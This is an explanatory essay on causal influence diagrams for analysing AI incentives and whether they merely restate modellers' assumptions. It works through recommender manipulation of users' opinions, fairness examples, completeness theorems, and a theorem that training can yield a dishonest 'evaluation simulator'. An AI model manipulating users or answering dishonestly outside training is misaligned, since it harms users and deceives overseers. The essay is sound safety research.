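# Do causal influence diagrams give insight into AI incentives, or restate the modeller's assumptions?

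## What a causal influence diagram is, and what the dispute is about

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision-maker, its objective and its surroundings. Its nodes stand for variables, and its arrows stand for causal influence or for the information the decision-maker has when it decides. AI safety researchers use CIDs to work out what an AI system would gain by knowing or controlling some part of the world, such as a user's opinions or the button that shuts the system down. The analysis doesn't require access to the system's internals, and a developer can do it before training the system.

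A person has to choose the variables in a causal influence diagram and draw the arrows. Critics argue that these choices already determine what the analysis will find, so the mathematics adds little.

### Incentives and training setups

An agent has an incentive to do something if doing it would help the agent attain its objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives everyday examples: a chess player often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, and a pilot has an incentive to move to a safe altitude. The concept is appealing because it applies equally to a chess program and an autopilot. One can predict a good deal about an agent by assuming only that it is "smart enough" to do what serves its goal. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions are imperfect. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox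 and colleagues note that other forces also shape behaviour, including limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm.

An agent's incentives depend on its surroundings as well as its goal. For example, a safe altitude for a helicopter may not be safe for an aeroplane. A machine-learning system's incentives also depend heavily on its training setup, meaning its objective, data and update procedure. Two systems that do the same job can have different incentives because their developers reward different things. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proposed the diagrams as a way to identify algorithms with problematic incentives and help design better ones.

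### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph with some extra markings. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Intervening on a variable means setting it, or changing the rule that produces it, from outside the model. This can change variables downstream, which are those reached by following the arrows forward, but not variables upstream.

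Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), uses a sprinkler and a lawn to show how causation differs from correlation. In 45% of cases the sprinkler is on and the grass is healthy, in 45% it is off and the grass is unhealthy, and the two mixed cases make up 5% each. Someone who sees healthy grass should put the probability that the sprinkler is on at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Someone who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 0.5. But turning the sprinkler on raises the probability of healthy grass from 0.5 to 0.9.

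All three answers use the same table of frequencies. The last two also require knowing that the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass. The table cannot show this, because a graph with the arrow reversed fits the frequencies just as well. Carey supplies the direction from common knowledge about lawns. Every causal graph depends on some knowledge of this kind, and the dispute about CIDs begins with that dependence.

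### Decisions, objectives and information

Suppose now that a gardener sets the sprinkler and wants the grass to be healthy. The sprinkler becomes a decision node, a variable the agent sets. The diagram also gains a utility node, a variable whose expected value the agent maximises. Here it equals 1 if the grass is healthy and 0 if not. The grass is a chance node, which is any variable that is neither a decision node nor a utility node.

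Arrows into chance nodes and utility nodes show causal influence. Arrows into a decision node are information links, often dotted, and show what the agent observes before it decides. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, but the system can observe only the step count from a fitness tracker. Their diagram has causal arrows from activity to step count, from activity to fitness and from calorie intake to fitness. It has one information link, from step count to calorie intake. The absence of a link from activity to calorie intake also represents an assumption, that the system cannot observe activity directly.

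A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Once the agent has a policy π, every variable in the model has a probability distribution, and the policy has an expected utility:

E_π[U] = Σ_u u · P_π(U = u)

This is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities under the policy. If there are several utility nodes, U is their sum. For the gardener, "always on" has an expected utility of 0.9 and "always off" has one of 0.1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. The formal definitions of incentives all concern what optimal policies do or could achieve.

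A CID does not contain the numbers needed to calculate expected utility. The modeller can turn it into a structural causal influence model by adding functions and probabilities that specify how each variable depends on its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Much of the interest in CIDs comes from tests that use only the arrows, so they give an answer even when nobody knows the numbers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) count this as both a strength and a weakness, since the arrows cannot show how strong an incentive is.

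### Origins

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices well. Carey traces them to work from 1976 and to a 1984 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. In an ordinary influence diagram, only the arrows leading out of decisions need to be read as causal. Judea Pearl's causal models, developed separately in computer science, supplied a general account of interventions and counterfactuals, and Philip Dawid combined the two traditions in 2002. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with first joining Pearl's approach to game theory, in diagrams with several agents. The application to AI incentives began with the 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, who used the diagrams to predict what a trained system would do rather than to advise a decision-maker, as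 decision analysts had. Later papers applied them to reward tampering, in which a system modifies its own reward function, and to deception and manipulation.

### A recommender that chooses posts

A recurring example in this literature is an AI system that chooses which posts to show a user. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, and they do not want it to make the user's clicks more predictable by showing polarising posts. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues draw two versions of the system.

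One version rewards actual clicks. Its decision node is the choice of posts, and its utility node is clicks. Its three chance nodes are the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions that the recommender can consult, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts, called the influenced opinions. The other version rewards predicted clicks, which a separately trained predictor works out from the model of the original opinions. Its diagram has the same decision and chance nodes as the first but differs in two arrows.

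| Arrow | Rewards actual clicks | Rewards predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions → model of original opinions | yes | yes |
| Model of original opinions → posts (information link) | yes | yes |
| Original opinions → influenced opinions | yes | yes |
| Posts → influenced opinions | yes | yes |
| Posts → utility node | yes | yes |
| Influenced opinions → utility node | yes | no |
| Model of original opinions → utility node | no | yes |

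When the reward is actual clicks, posts affect utility in two ways. People click on what already interests them, and posts also change what interests them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, in which case the recommender could raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions. When the reward is predicted clicks, posts can still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the utility node, so the change does not affect the recommender's utility. The diagram with actual clicks therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions (the agent may be able to gain utility by influencing them through its decision), and the diagram with predicted clicks does not.

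Koen Holtman, a researcher who has worked on similar designs, gives a numerical example of the difference in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, an online critique of the redesign. The recommender picks a sequence of five posts, and at each one the user either clicks the link to it or leaves the site. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5. The probability for a first panda post is only 0.4, but reading it changes the user's opinion of pandas, and from then on the user clicks on every panda post. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks, while five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or about 0.97. A recommender that maximises actual clicks shows pandas. The redesigned recommender maximises the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. Without the change of opinion, every panda post has a click probability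 of 0.4 and five of them bring about 0.66 expected clicks, so it shows cats.

The redesign works only if the prediction is about the user's original opinions. A predictor could learn the effect of earlier posts from its training data. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest having it predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post. Carey diagrams the same remedy with different variables, making the reward the number of clicks the user would give after seeing inert posts, which don't change opinions.

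### The dispute

The strongest form of the criticism is that all the difficulty lies in the modelling, and the theorem is only an easy last step. On this view, the recommender rewarded for actual clicks has a troubling incentive and the one rewarded for predicted clicks lacks it because the modeller drew an arrow from influenced opinions to utility in only the first diagram. The modeller also chose to include influenced opinions as a variable. Anyone who could draw both diagrams correctly already understood why actual clicks are a risky reward, and someone who misunderstood the system would have drawn a wrong diagram and derived a wrong conclusion from it just as rigorously.

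People who use the diagrams concede parts of this. Holtman, in the same discussion, describes the number of nodes on a path as a choice of abstraction level, not a fact about the world. Carey writes that verdicts about instrumental control incentives "can be sensitive to the modelling assumptions", and gives a case in which two diagrams of the same physical system yield opposite answers. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on the design of personal AI agents, calls the analysis descriptive, in that it takes a causal graph as given and derives the agent's incentives from it. The critics object that the graph already contains the modeller's assumptions.

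Defenders have two main replies, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues made early versions of both in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). The first is that a diagram makes a design's objective and causal assumptions explicit, so other people can criticise them. The second is that a common notation lets developers compare training setups and their assumptions before they train anything.

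Whether these replies succeed depends on what is meant by saying that a diagram restates its author's assumptions. The complaint can be logical, psychological or evidential. The papers do not separate these three versions, but each needs a different answer.

Read as a point about logic, the complaint is that the conclusion follows from the premises, which is true of any valid deduction. Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms, and nobody counts that against geometry. If Miller and colleagues (2019), whom Carey and colleagues cite, are right that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions, then a critic can't reasonably ask for a method that assumes less.

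The psychological complaint is that the modeller learns nothing new. Whether this is true depends on the modeller and the diagram. The rules of chess and the position on the board settle whether White can force mate, yet a player can study the board for an hour and not see the answer. The recommender diagram has six arrows, and a designer who has drawn them has probably already noticed the route through the user's opinions. A much larger diagram might surprise its author, and a small one might surprise a colleague. Only evidence about how people reason with and without diagrams can show how often diagrams teach them something new.

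The evidential complaint is that the diagram gives no evidence for its claim about the real system. A company could draw the diagram with predicted clicks in good faith even though its predictor does respond to changed opinions. Holtman finds an assumption of this sort in the information link from the model of original opinions to the posts. The link presupposes a fairly accurate model of each user, which would be very difficult to build from that user's past clicks alone. Evidence for an arrow has to come from outside the diagram, such as from the system's code, an experiment or knowledge of its users. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues accept that the analyst must know the causal relationships, but reply that in AI design these often follow directly from the developers' own choices about the agent and its objective. This reply works fairly well for predicted clicks, which the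 developers' own software computes from inputs they select. It works less well for the arrows from posts to opinions and from opinions to actual clicks, because those are claims about how people behave.

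## How conclusions are derived from the graph

An analyst derives an agent's incentives from a diagram using graphical criteria, which are tests on the arrows alone. Each criterion is linked by a theorem to a formal definition of an incentive. The definition is stated for a structural causal influence model, which adds functions and probabilities to the diagram. For diagrams with one decision, there are four main definitions, each with its own criterion.

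### Four definitions

Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The format affects attendance, and attendance affects test results. Student illness and the number of graduate students in the class also affect attendance. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students and has read the reviews of a recent paper, but cannot know in advance who will be ill.

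A variable X has value of information if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by observing X before making its decision D:

max_π E_π[U] with the link X → D > max_π E_π[U] without it

Student illness can have value of information for the lecturer, who might put the lecture online after learning that half the class was ill. The definition of value of information excludes variables downstream of the decision, because an arrow from one of them back to the decision would create a cycle.

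A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing the rule that produces it. If g is a new rule for X and U_g is the utility under that rule, the condition is:

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g]

The lecturer would gain from deciding who falls ill, although no lecturer can do that. Carey and colleagues object that concepts like this one overstate the incentives that shape behaviour. By this definition, a chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

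The other two concepts depend on what the agent can observe and influence. The agent has a response incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change its decision in some circumstances. The number of graduate students can meet this condition, but illness cannot because the lecturer has no way to observe it.

An instrumental control incentive concerns the effect of the decision on utility by way of X. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the decision were d, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if the agent kept its actual decision but X took the value X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative decision d,

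E_π*[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o]

where o is what the agent observes. For the lecturer, the comparison is between the test results under the chosen format and the results under the same format with the attendance that the other format would have produced. If the two differ, the lecturer's influence on attendance matters for the lecturer's goal.

### Useless observations

Three of the four tests require the analyst to work out which observations an optimal policy can ignore. The tool for this is d-separation, a rule for reading statistical independence off a causal graph. It considers every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows on the path point. A set of variables blocks a path in two cases:

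- The path passes through a member of the set in a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), with B as the member.
- The path passes through a collider, which is a variable where two arrowheads meet (A → B ← C), and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it belongs to the set.

If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. The two variables are then independent given the set, whatever the probabilities in the model.

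The rule for colliders is less intuitive. Suppose that a hallway lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is up with probability 0.5, independently of the other. An agent sees the lamp and earns 1 for correctly guessing the position of the second switch. The first switch has no influence on the second, and they have no common cause. But the path between them through the lamp is open, because the lamp is a collider and the agent observes it. The agent learns nothing about the second switch from the lamp alone or from the first switch alone, but it can work out the second switch's position from both. Observing the first switch therefore raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 1, but an agent that could not see the lamp would gain nothing from observing the first switch.

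An observation is useless, or "nonrequisite", if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. Deleting the information links from all useless observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that some optimal policy uses only the links that remain.

| Incentive | Test on the arrows | Variables that pass in the lecture example |
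|---|---|---|
| Value of information | With the link X → D added, X is not a useless observation | Student illness, number of graduate students |
| Response incentive | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision | Number of graduate students |
| Value of control | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node | Student illness, number of graduate students, attendance |
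| Instrumental control incentive | The diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node | Attendance |

The paper reviews fail all four tests. The original diagram has a directed path from the reviews through the lecturer's decision to the test results, so without the deletion, the lecturer would seem to benefit from controlling the reviews.

### Sound and complete tests

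A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no choice of functions and probabilities that fits the diagram can produce that incentive. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one such choice does produce it. Ruling out more incentives than a complete test does would require information beyond the arrows.

The soundness proof for instrumental control incentives has two cases. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision cannot change X, so X_d equals X. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, changing X cannot change utility. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U, so the inequality in the definition cannot hold.

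Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by assuming that a path exists and building a model in which the incentive appears. For instrumental control, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1. If X instead took the value it would have after a decision of 0, utility would fall from 1 to 0, so the incentive is present.

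X has value of information only if the graph contains two paths. The control path is a directed path from the decision to utility. The info path connects X to utility and is not blocked by the decision or the other observations. When both paths exist, it is possible to build a model in which observing X raises expected utility. If the info path has no colliders, a fair coin flip on the path is copied to both X and the utility node, and utility is 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. An agent that observes X gets an expected utility of 1, and one that does not gets 0.5. If the info path has colliders, each collider records whether its two neighbours on the path differ. The agent can work out the last coin on the path from X and the observed colliders, but without X it can only guess.

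Similar constructions work for the other two tests. If a variable has a directed path to utility that avoids the decision, there is a model in which its value adds directly to utility. If its only path goes through the decision, there is a model in which it carries information that the decision needs.

These models are artificial, and a real system need not resemble them. The completeness theorems therefore show only that an incentive is possible, while the soundness theorems rule one out for every set of numbers. Carey lists this asymmetry among the method's limitations.

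### The recommender in numbers

To see what the numbers add, suppose that a user of the recommender from the previous section clicks with probability 0.5, or 0.8 once the user's opinions have shifted. An extreme post shifts them with probability 0.6, and a neutral post never does. For simplicity, assume that the choice of post affects clicks only through opinions.

If the reward is actual clicks, the expected utilities are:

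extreme post: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

neutral post: 0.5

The optimal policy shows the extreme post. If the recommender still showed the extreme post but the user's opinions were as they would be after a neutral one, expected utility would be 0.5 instead of 0.68. The model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions.

If the reward is the number of clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, each post has an expected utility of 0.5. Replacing the influenced opinions with any others doesn't change that utility, so the recommender has no incentive to influence them. But nothing in its objective stops it from showing the extreme post and shifting opinions as a side effect.

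Changing the numbers can change the first result but not the second. Let s be the probability that an extreme post shifts opinions and c the probability of a click after a shift. With actual clicks as the reward, an extreme post has expected utility 0.5 + s(c − 0.5). If c is 0.5, shifted users click no more than others and the incentive disappears, although the diagram still admits it. If c is 0.3 and s is still 0.6, an extreme post has expected utility 0.38 and the recommender shows the neutral one. The formal definition still counts this as an instrumental control incentive because the effect on opinions matters for utility, even though the recommender gains by leaving opinions alone. With predicted clicks as the reward, the expected utility is 0.5 for every s and c, so a developer who trusts the arrows can rule out the incentive without measuring either number.

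### How obvious the results are

The charge of triviality is most convincing against the test for instrumental control. Instrumental control is defined by whether the decision affects utility through X, and the test checks this by following the arrows the modeller drew to show which variables affect which. For the recommender rewarded for actual clicks, the completeness theorem adds only that no better test on the same arrows could rule out the incentive. This is worth knowing, but the designer learns little about recommenders from it.

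Tests that use d-separation can give less obvious results, even for the recommender. With actual clicks as the reward, the diagram admits value of information for the user's original opinions, because they affect the influenced opinions and so the clicks. It no longer does when the reward is predicted clicks, because the recommender already observes the model of the user's opinions, and the prediction depends on the original opinions only through that model. The redesigned recommender would therefore gain nothing from learning where the model is wrong about a user. This follows from the same arrows that remove the incentive to shift opinions, but a designer thinking only about manipulation could easily miss it.

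Everitt and colleagues give a longer example about fairness. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and does not want it to treat them differently by race or gender. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school. In this hypothetical group, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The utility node represents the accuracy of the prediction, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

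High school is a useful observation because the path from high school through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender is not useful. Apart from the path that goes directly through the prediction to accuracy, its only path to accuracy passes through the prediction as a collider and then through high school, where it is blocked because the predictor observes high school. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender to the prediction but keeps the link from high school. The reduced graph has a directed path from race through high school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race even though the predictor never observes it, but admits none on gender, which the predictor does observe.

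Under counterfactual fairness, a prediction is fair if changing an applicant's race or gender, along with whatever depends on it, would not have changed the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this standard for an attribute exactly when the model has a response incentive on that attribute. They suggest preventing the predictor from observing the applicant's high school.

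While the predictor observes high school, race has a possible response incentive but no value of information, because it adds no information about the grade beyond what high school already provides. After the redesign, race has no response incentive but has possible value of information. A predictor that later gained access to race, perhaps through an unexpected correlation with another input, could use it to improve its accuracy. A designer who checked only one of the two properties would therefore misjudge one of the designs.

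The diagram alone does not settle whether there is a response incentive on race. Suppose half the applicants come from each of two schools, and 80% of students from the first school and 40% from the second get good grades. A predictor that sees the school predicts good grades for the first and poor grades for the second, and is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Without the school, it predicts good grades for everyone and is right with probability 0.6. If 60% of students from the second school get good grades instead, the best prediction is good grades for everyone. Accuracy is then 0.7 with or without the school, and there is no response incentive on race, although the diagram has not changed.

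Carey points out that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits it. He suggests adapting an existing theorem that variables joined by an open path are dependent for almost all choices of probabilities. The recommender with actual clicks fits a result of that kind, since the incentive disappears only if s is exactly 0 or c is exactly 0.5. In the grade example, however, the response incentive disappears for every second-school figure above 50%. This rules out a theorem that response incentives are present for almost all numbers whenever the arrows admit them, so a positive result from the response test is weaker evidence than it may seem.

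There is some evidence that specialists find the general rules difficult. Everitt and colleagues report that Nielsen and Jensen proposed a criterion for value of information in 1999 and tried to prove it complete. Taken literally, their criterion holds fixed the observation being tested, so in the grade example it would miss the value of high school. Their proof showed only that utility depends statistically on an observation, which does not imply that observing it raises the utility an agent can attain. The second set of school figures is a counterexample. The mistake concerned a general theorem, though, and a person reading a seven-node diagram might still have got the right answer by thinking about schools.

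### Several decisions

Many AI systems make a series of decisions, and an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9, 9 and one decision for each digit. If the agent has set the first digit to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the second digit. If it has set the first digit to 8, nothing it does with the second can open the lock, so it has no such incentive.

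The single-decision tests remain sound when a diagram has several decisions. Carey shows that an analyst can treat every decision except one as a chance node and apply the single-decision test for a response or instrumental control incentive. If the test excludes the incentive, the agent does not have it at that decision, whatever policy it follows at the others. Completeness is much harder to prove, because a later decision can invalidate the models that the single-decision proofs rely on.

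van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, gave the first complete criterion for diagrams with several decisions. It applies to soluble diagrams, in which the agent can always choose an optimal rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything satisfies this, and so does one that forgets only what no longer matters. The test deletes useless information links one at a time, because deleting one can make another useless, and the order of deletion does not affect the result. If a link from a chance node survives, the observation has value in at least one model.

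Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) illustrate the difficulty in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* with a diagram in which two decisions both observe a coin. The first decision affects a signal, the second observes the signal, and only the second directly affects the payoff. The question is whether observing the coin could ever be necessary for the first decision. The single-decision construction would give a payoff of 1 if the final choice matched the coin. But the second decision can match the coin without the signal, so in this model the first decision's observation is unnecessary.

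The solution is to give the agent another task at the second decision. The model adds two hidden random bits, numbered 0 and 1, and the signal determines which one the agent sees at that decision. The agent must then name a bit by number and state its value, earning one point if the value is right and another if the number matches the coin. To be sure of both points, it must see the bit whose number matches the coin, which it can guarantee only by observing the coin at the first decision. With that observation, the agent earns 2 points. Without it, the numbers match only half the time, and the agent can expect at most 1.75.

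Remembered decisions cause a separate problem. Suppose an agent makes two decisions that both affect its utility, and it can observe the first when making the second. The link between them passes the d-separation test, but van Merwijk and colleagues point out that the observation has no value, because the agent can fix the best first choice in advance and doesn't need to observe it later. Their theorem therefore covers only observations of chance nodes.

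Even simple cases were unsettled for insoluble diagrams. In one of them, the first decision observes a coin, the second observes only the first decision, and the payoff is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. If the first decision copies the coin, the second can copy the first, which raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. The diagram is insoluble because the best choice for the second decision depends on how the first encodes the coin's value. Carey, Lee and Evans report that none of the existing criteria settled whether the second decision could benefit from observing the first, although a reader can quickly work out that it can.

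The strongest test for such diagrams is Lee and Bareinboim's (2020). It is sound, but in July 2024 it was still unknown whether it is complete. Carey, Lee and Evans proved that one of its conditions is necessary. If that condition fails for every observation in a diagram, and the observations and decisions pass the basic single-decision tests, every observation has value in at least one model. This was difficult to prove partly because an intermediate decision can compute the needed information and pass it on, which leaves the original observation with no value. Their models prevent this by letting the intermediate decision transmit only one bit when the later decision needs two.

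These results show that not all the mathematics is trivial, but they matter less for safety than their difficulty suggests. A developer who wants to rule out an incentive needs a sound test, and sound tests already exist. A complete test would help when a sound test fails to rule out an incentive and the analyst cannot tell whether the incentive is really possible or the test is too weak.

### An impossibility theorem from 2026

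*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove a different kind of result. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. In one example, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The engineer may label all the training examples correctly and still miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. Two policies fit the training data perfectly. One gives the answer the system believes to be true. The other gives the answer the engineer would give, and Friedl and colleagues call an agent that follows it an evaluation simulator.

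Their main theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and the agent is never mistaken about what it observes.
- The training reward depends only on variables the developers can observe, and it pays for answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but does make some in at least one situation outside it.
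- Training is indifferent between agents that behave optimally on the training data, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two utility functions, one that rewards the answer most likely to be true and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same policies are optimal for both as long as the evaluator is always right, but the functions reward different answers when it errs. An agent that pursues the second function therefore does perfectly in training and answers dishonestly elsewhere.

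A companion theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes in training follow a pattern the agent can learn. Every optimal agent is then an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator's answer earns more reward than the true one. This theorem also relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that agents able to adapt to a wide range of changes must have learned the causal structure of their environment.

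The diagram mainly helps to state the problem here. The missing arrow from the truth to the reward means that developers cannot reward honesty about what they cannot observe. Interventions represent changes between training and later use, and a second model represents the agent's beliefs, so that honesty can be defined separately from truth. But the proof of the main theorem does not use any of the four tests or follow any path through the graph. Its central step is that two reward functions can agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, which does not need a diagram.

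The objection that the diagrams restate assumptions partly applies to this theorem too. If training may produce any agent that does well on the training data, and an evaluation simulator does well on that data, it follows almost immediately that training may produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem does not give the probability of this happening. A real training process may favour some of these agents over others, and the theorem does not apply to a process that reliably excludes evaluation simulators. It does establish that perfect feedback does not guarantee honesty, so a developer needs some further reason to expect an honest system. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods might provide one, because they examine a system's internals and could supply feedback based on more than its answers.

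## How the choice of arrows fixes the answer

Every test in the previous section starts from a given set of arrows. One wrong arrow can reverse the result, and watching the agent may never reveal the mistake, because models with different arrows can produce the same data.

### Same data, different incentives

Carey demonstrates this with two small models. In both, the agent sets D to 0 or 1, and a variable W copies D. In model A, utility is U = W + D, so the diagram has an arrow from W to U. In model B, utility is U = 2D and there is no such arrow.

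| | Model A: U = W + D | Model B: U = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Utility when the agent chooses D = 0, so W = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility when the agent chooses D = 1, so W = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Utility when D = 1 but W takes the value it would have after D = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility when someone sets W = 1 while D = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Instrumental control incentive on W | yes | no |

The first two rows contain everything an observer could learn from the agent's own choices, and they are the same in both models. The best decision is 1 in either case. Half of the resulting utility comes through W in model A, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on W, but none of it does in model B. To find out which model is right, someone has to vary W independently of D, for example by setting W to 1 while D is 0.

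Suppose D = 1 is an extreme post, W = 1 is a shift in the user's opinions and U is the number of clicks. In model A, the post gets one click directly and another by shifting the user's opinions. In model B, it gets both clicks directly, and the shift in opinions is a side effect. If extreme posts always shift opinions and nothing else does, the click records fit both models equally well. A developer could tell the models apart by showing neutral posts to users whose opinions had shifted for some other reason.

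Decision analysts could accept either diagram, because their convention requires only the effects of decisions to be causal. Carey concludes that incentive analysis needs a stronger convention, in which the arrows between other variables are also causal claims.

Carey also states that W has positive value of control in model A. This is wrong if W, like D, can only be 0 or 1. Choosing D = 1 already gives the agent W = 1 and the maximum utility of 2, so choosing W separately cannot raise its utility. If W could also be 2, control over it would raise the maximum to 3. Diagram A therefore admits value of control for W while diagram B rules it out, but when W is limited to 0 or 1, it has no value of control in either model.

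In Carey's second pair of models, the arrow between Y and W changes direction. The two variables are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with even odds. In the first model Y is random and W copies it, and in the second W is random and Y copies it. The agent observes W, and its utility is again W + D. It always does best to choose D = 1, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the agent could also set Y to 1, W would become 1 in the first model and utility would rise to 2. In the second model W would stay random and expected utility would remain at 1.5.

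Carey uses the same pair to show that response incentives depend on the direction of the arrow. With this utility, neither model has a response incentive, because D = 1 is best whatever the agent observes. The first diagram still admits one on Y, which appears under a different utility. If the agent instead gets utility 1 when its decision matches W and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy copies W. Changing Y then changes the decision in the first model but not in the second.

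The direction of the arrow could determine whether a lender is treating people fairly. Suppose Y is an applicant's health, W is employment, and the lender sees only employment and wants to lend to people with jobs. If poor health causes unemployment, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to health, because the same applicant, if healthier, would have had a job and received the loan. If unemployment causes poor health, improving an applicant's health would not change the lender's decision. The lender's records could be the same in both cases.

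### Why incentives require causal knowledge

Carey's examples show that no method can infer an agent's incentives from records of its behaviour alone. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves a related result about people who adapt to an automated classifier. In its main example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions, so applicants who know this contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has given them an incentive to improve. If being a good engineer merely leads people to contribute, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores but not their skill, which Miller and colleagues call gaming.

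Miller and colleagues consider a hypothetical procedure that takes data about people and the costs of changing each of their features, then either finds a classifier that makes people improve or reports that none exists. They show that anyone with such a procedure could work out the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, given only which variables are directly connected. For example, an investigator could find the direction between contributions and skill by requesting a classifier that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. If contributions affect skill, the procedure finds one. If the arrow runs the other way, changing contributions cannot affect skill, so the procedure reports that no such classifier exists. Each connection takes one such request. Since data alone generally cannot determine these directions, the procedure must use causal knowledge from another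 source.

The proof assumes that wherever there is an arrow, some change to the cause raises the average value of the effect. This assumption fails if, for example, Y equals X multiplied by independent noise with an average of zero, because changing X then alters how widely Y varies but not its average.

Even with the right arrows, the company would need to know what applicants find easy to change. Miller and colleagues describe a classifier that rewards only an effect of skill but still leads people to become more skilled. This happens when improving a cause of skill and the rewarded feature together takes less effort than changing the rewarded feature alone. For example, if studying makes it easier to contribute to projects, a reward for contributions could lead applicants to study.

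Defenders of causal influence diagrams can cite the theorem as a reason to write causal knowledge down instead of leaving it implicit, and critics can cite it as confirmation that finding the arrows is the hard part. Any other successful method of designing incentives would face the same difficulty, though. Miller and colleagues say they have proved only that designing incentives without causal modelling is unlikely to work, not that causal modelling is infeasible.

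Sometimes the question of which way an arrow points has no useful answer. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that people often change an observed feature by changing something unobserved. An applicant's score in a coding test might rise because they have learned to program or because they have memorised the answers. Only the first makes them a better engineer, so classifying the score itself as a cause of skill or as a mere sign of it would be misleading. The modeller would have to add the unobserved variables.

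### One recommender diagram, two readings

Two people can read a diagram differently and disagree about manipulation even when every arrow in it is correct. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. The paper uses a mechanised causal graph, which adds a node for the rule, or mechanism, behind each variable. An arrow between two mechanisms means that changing one changes the other.

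They explain the idea with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and moves left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of finding it are:

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

The mouse learns to go right. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left in 90% of rounds, the mouse will learn to go left. The rule for placing the cheese therefore has an arrow to the mouse's policy. So does the rule for slipping, because a mouse that slipped 75% of the time would do better by going left. Moving the cheese in a single round, without warning, would not change the policy. An ordinary causal influence diagram shows what happens within one round, while the mechanised graph also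 shows how rules adapt over many rounds.

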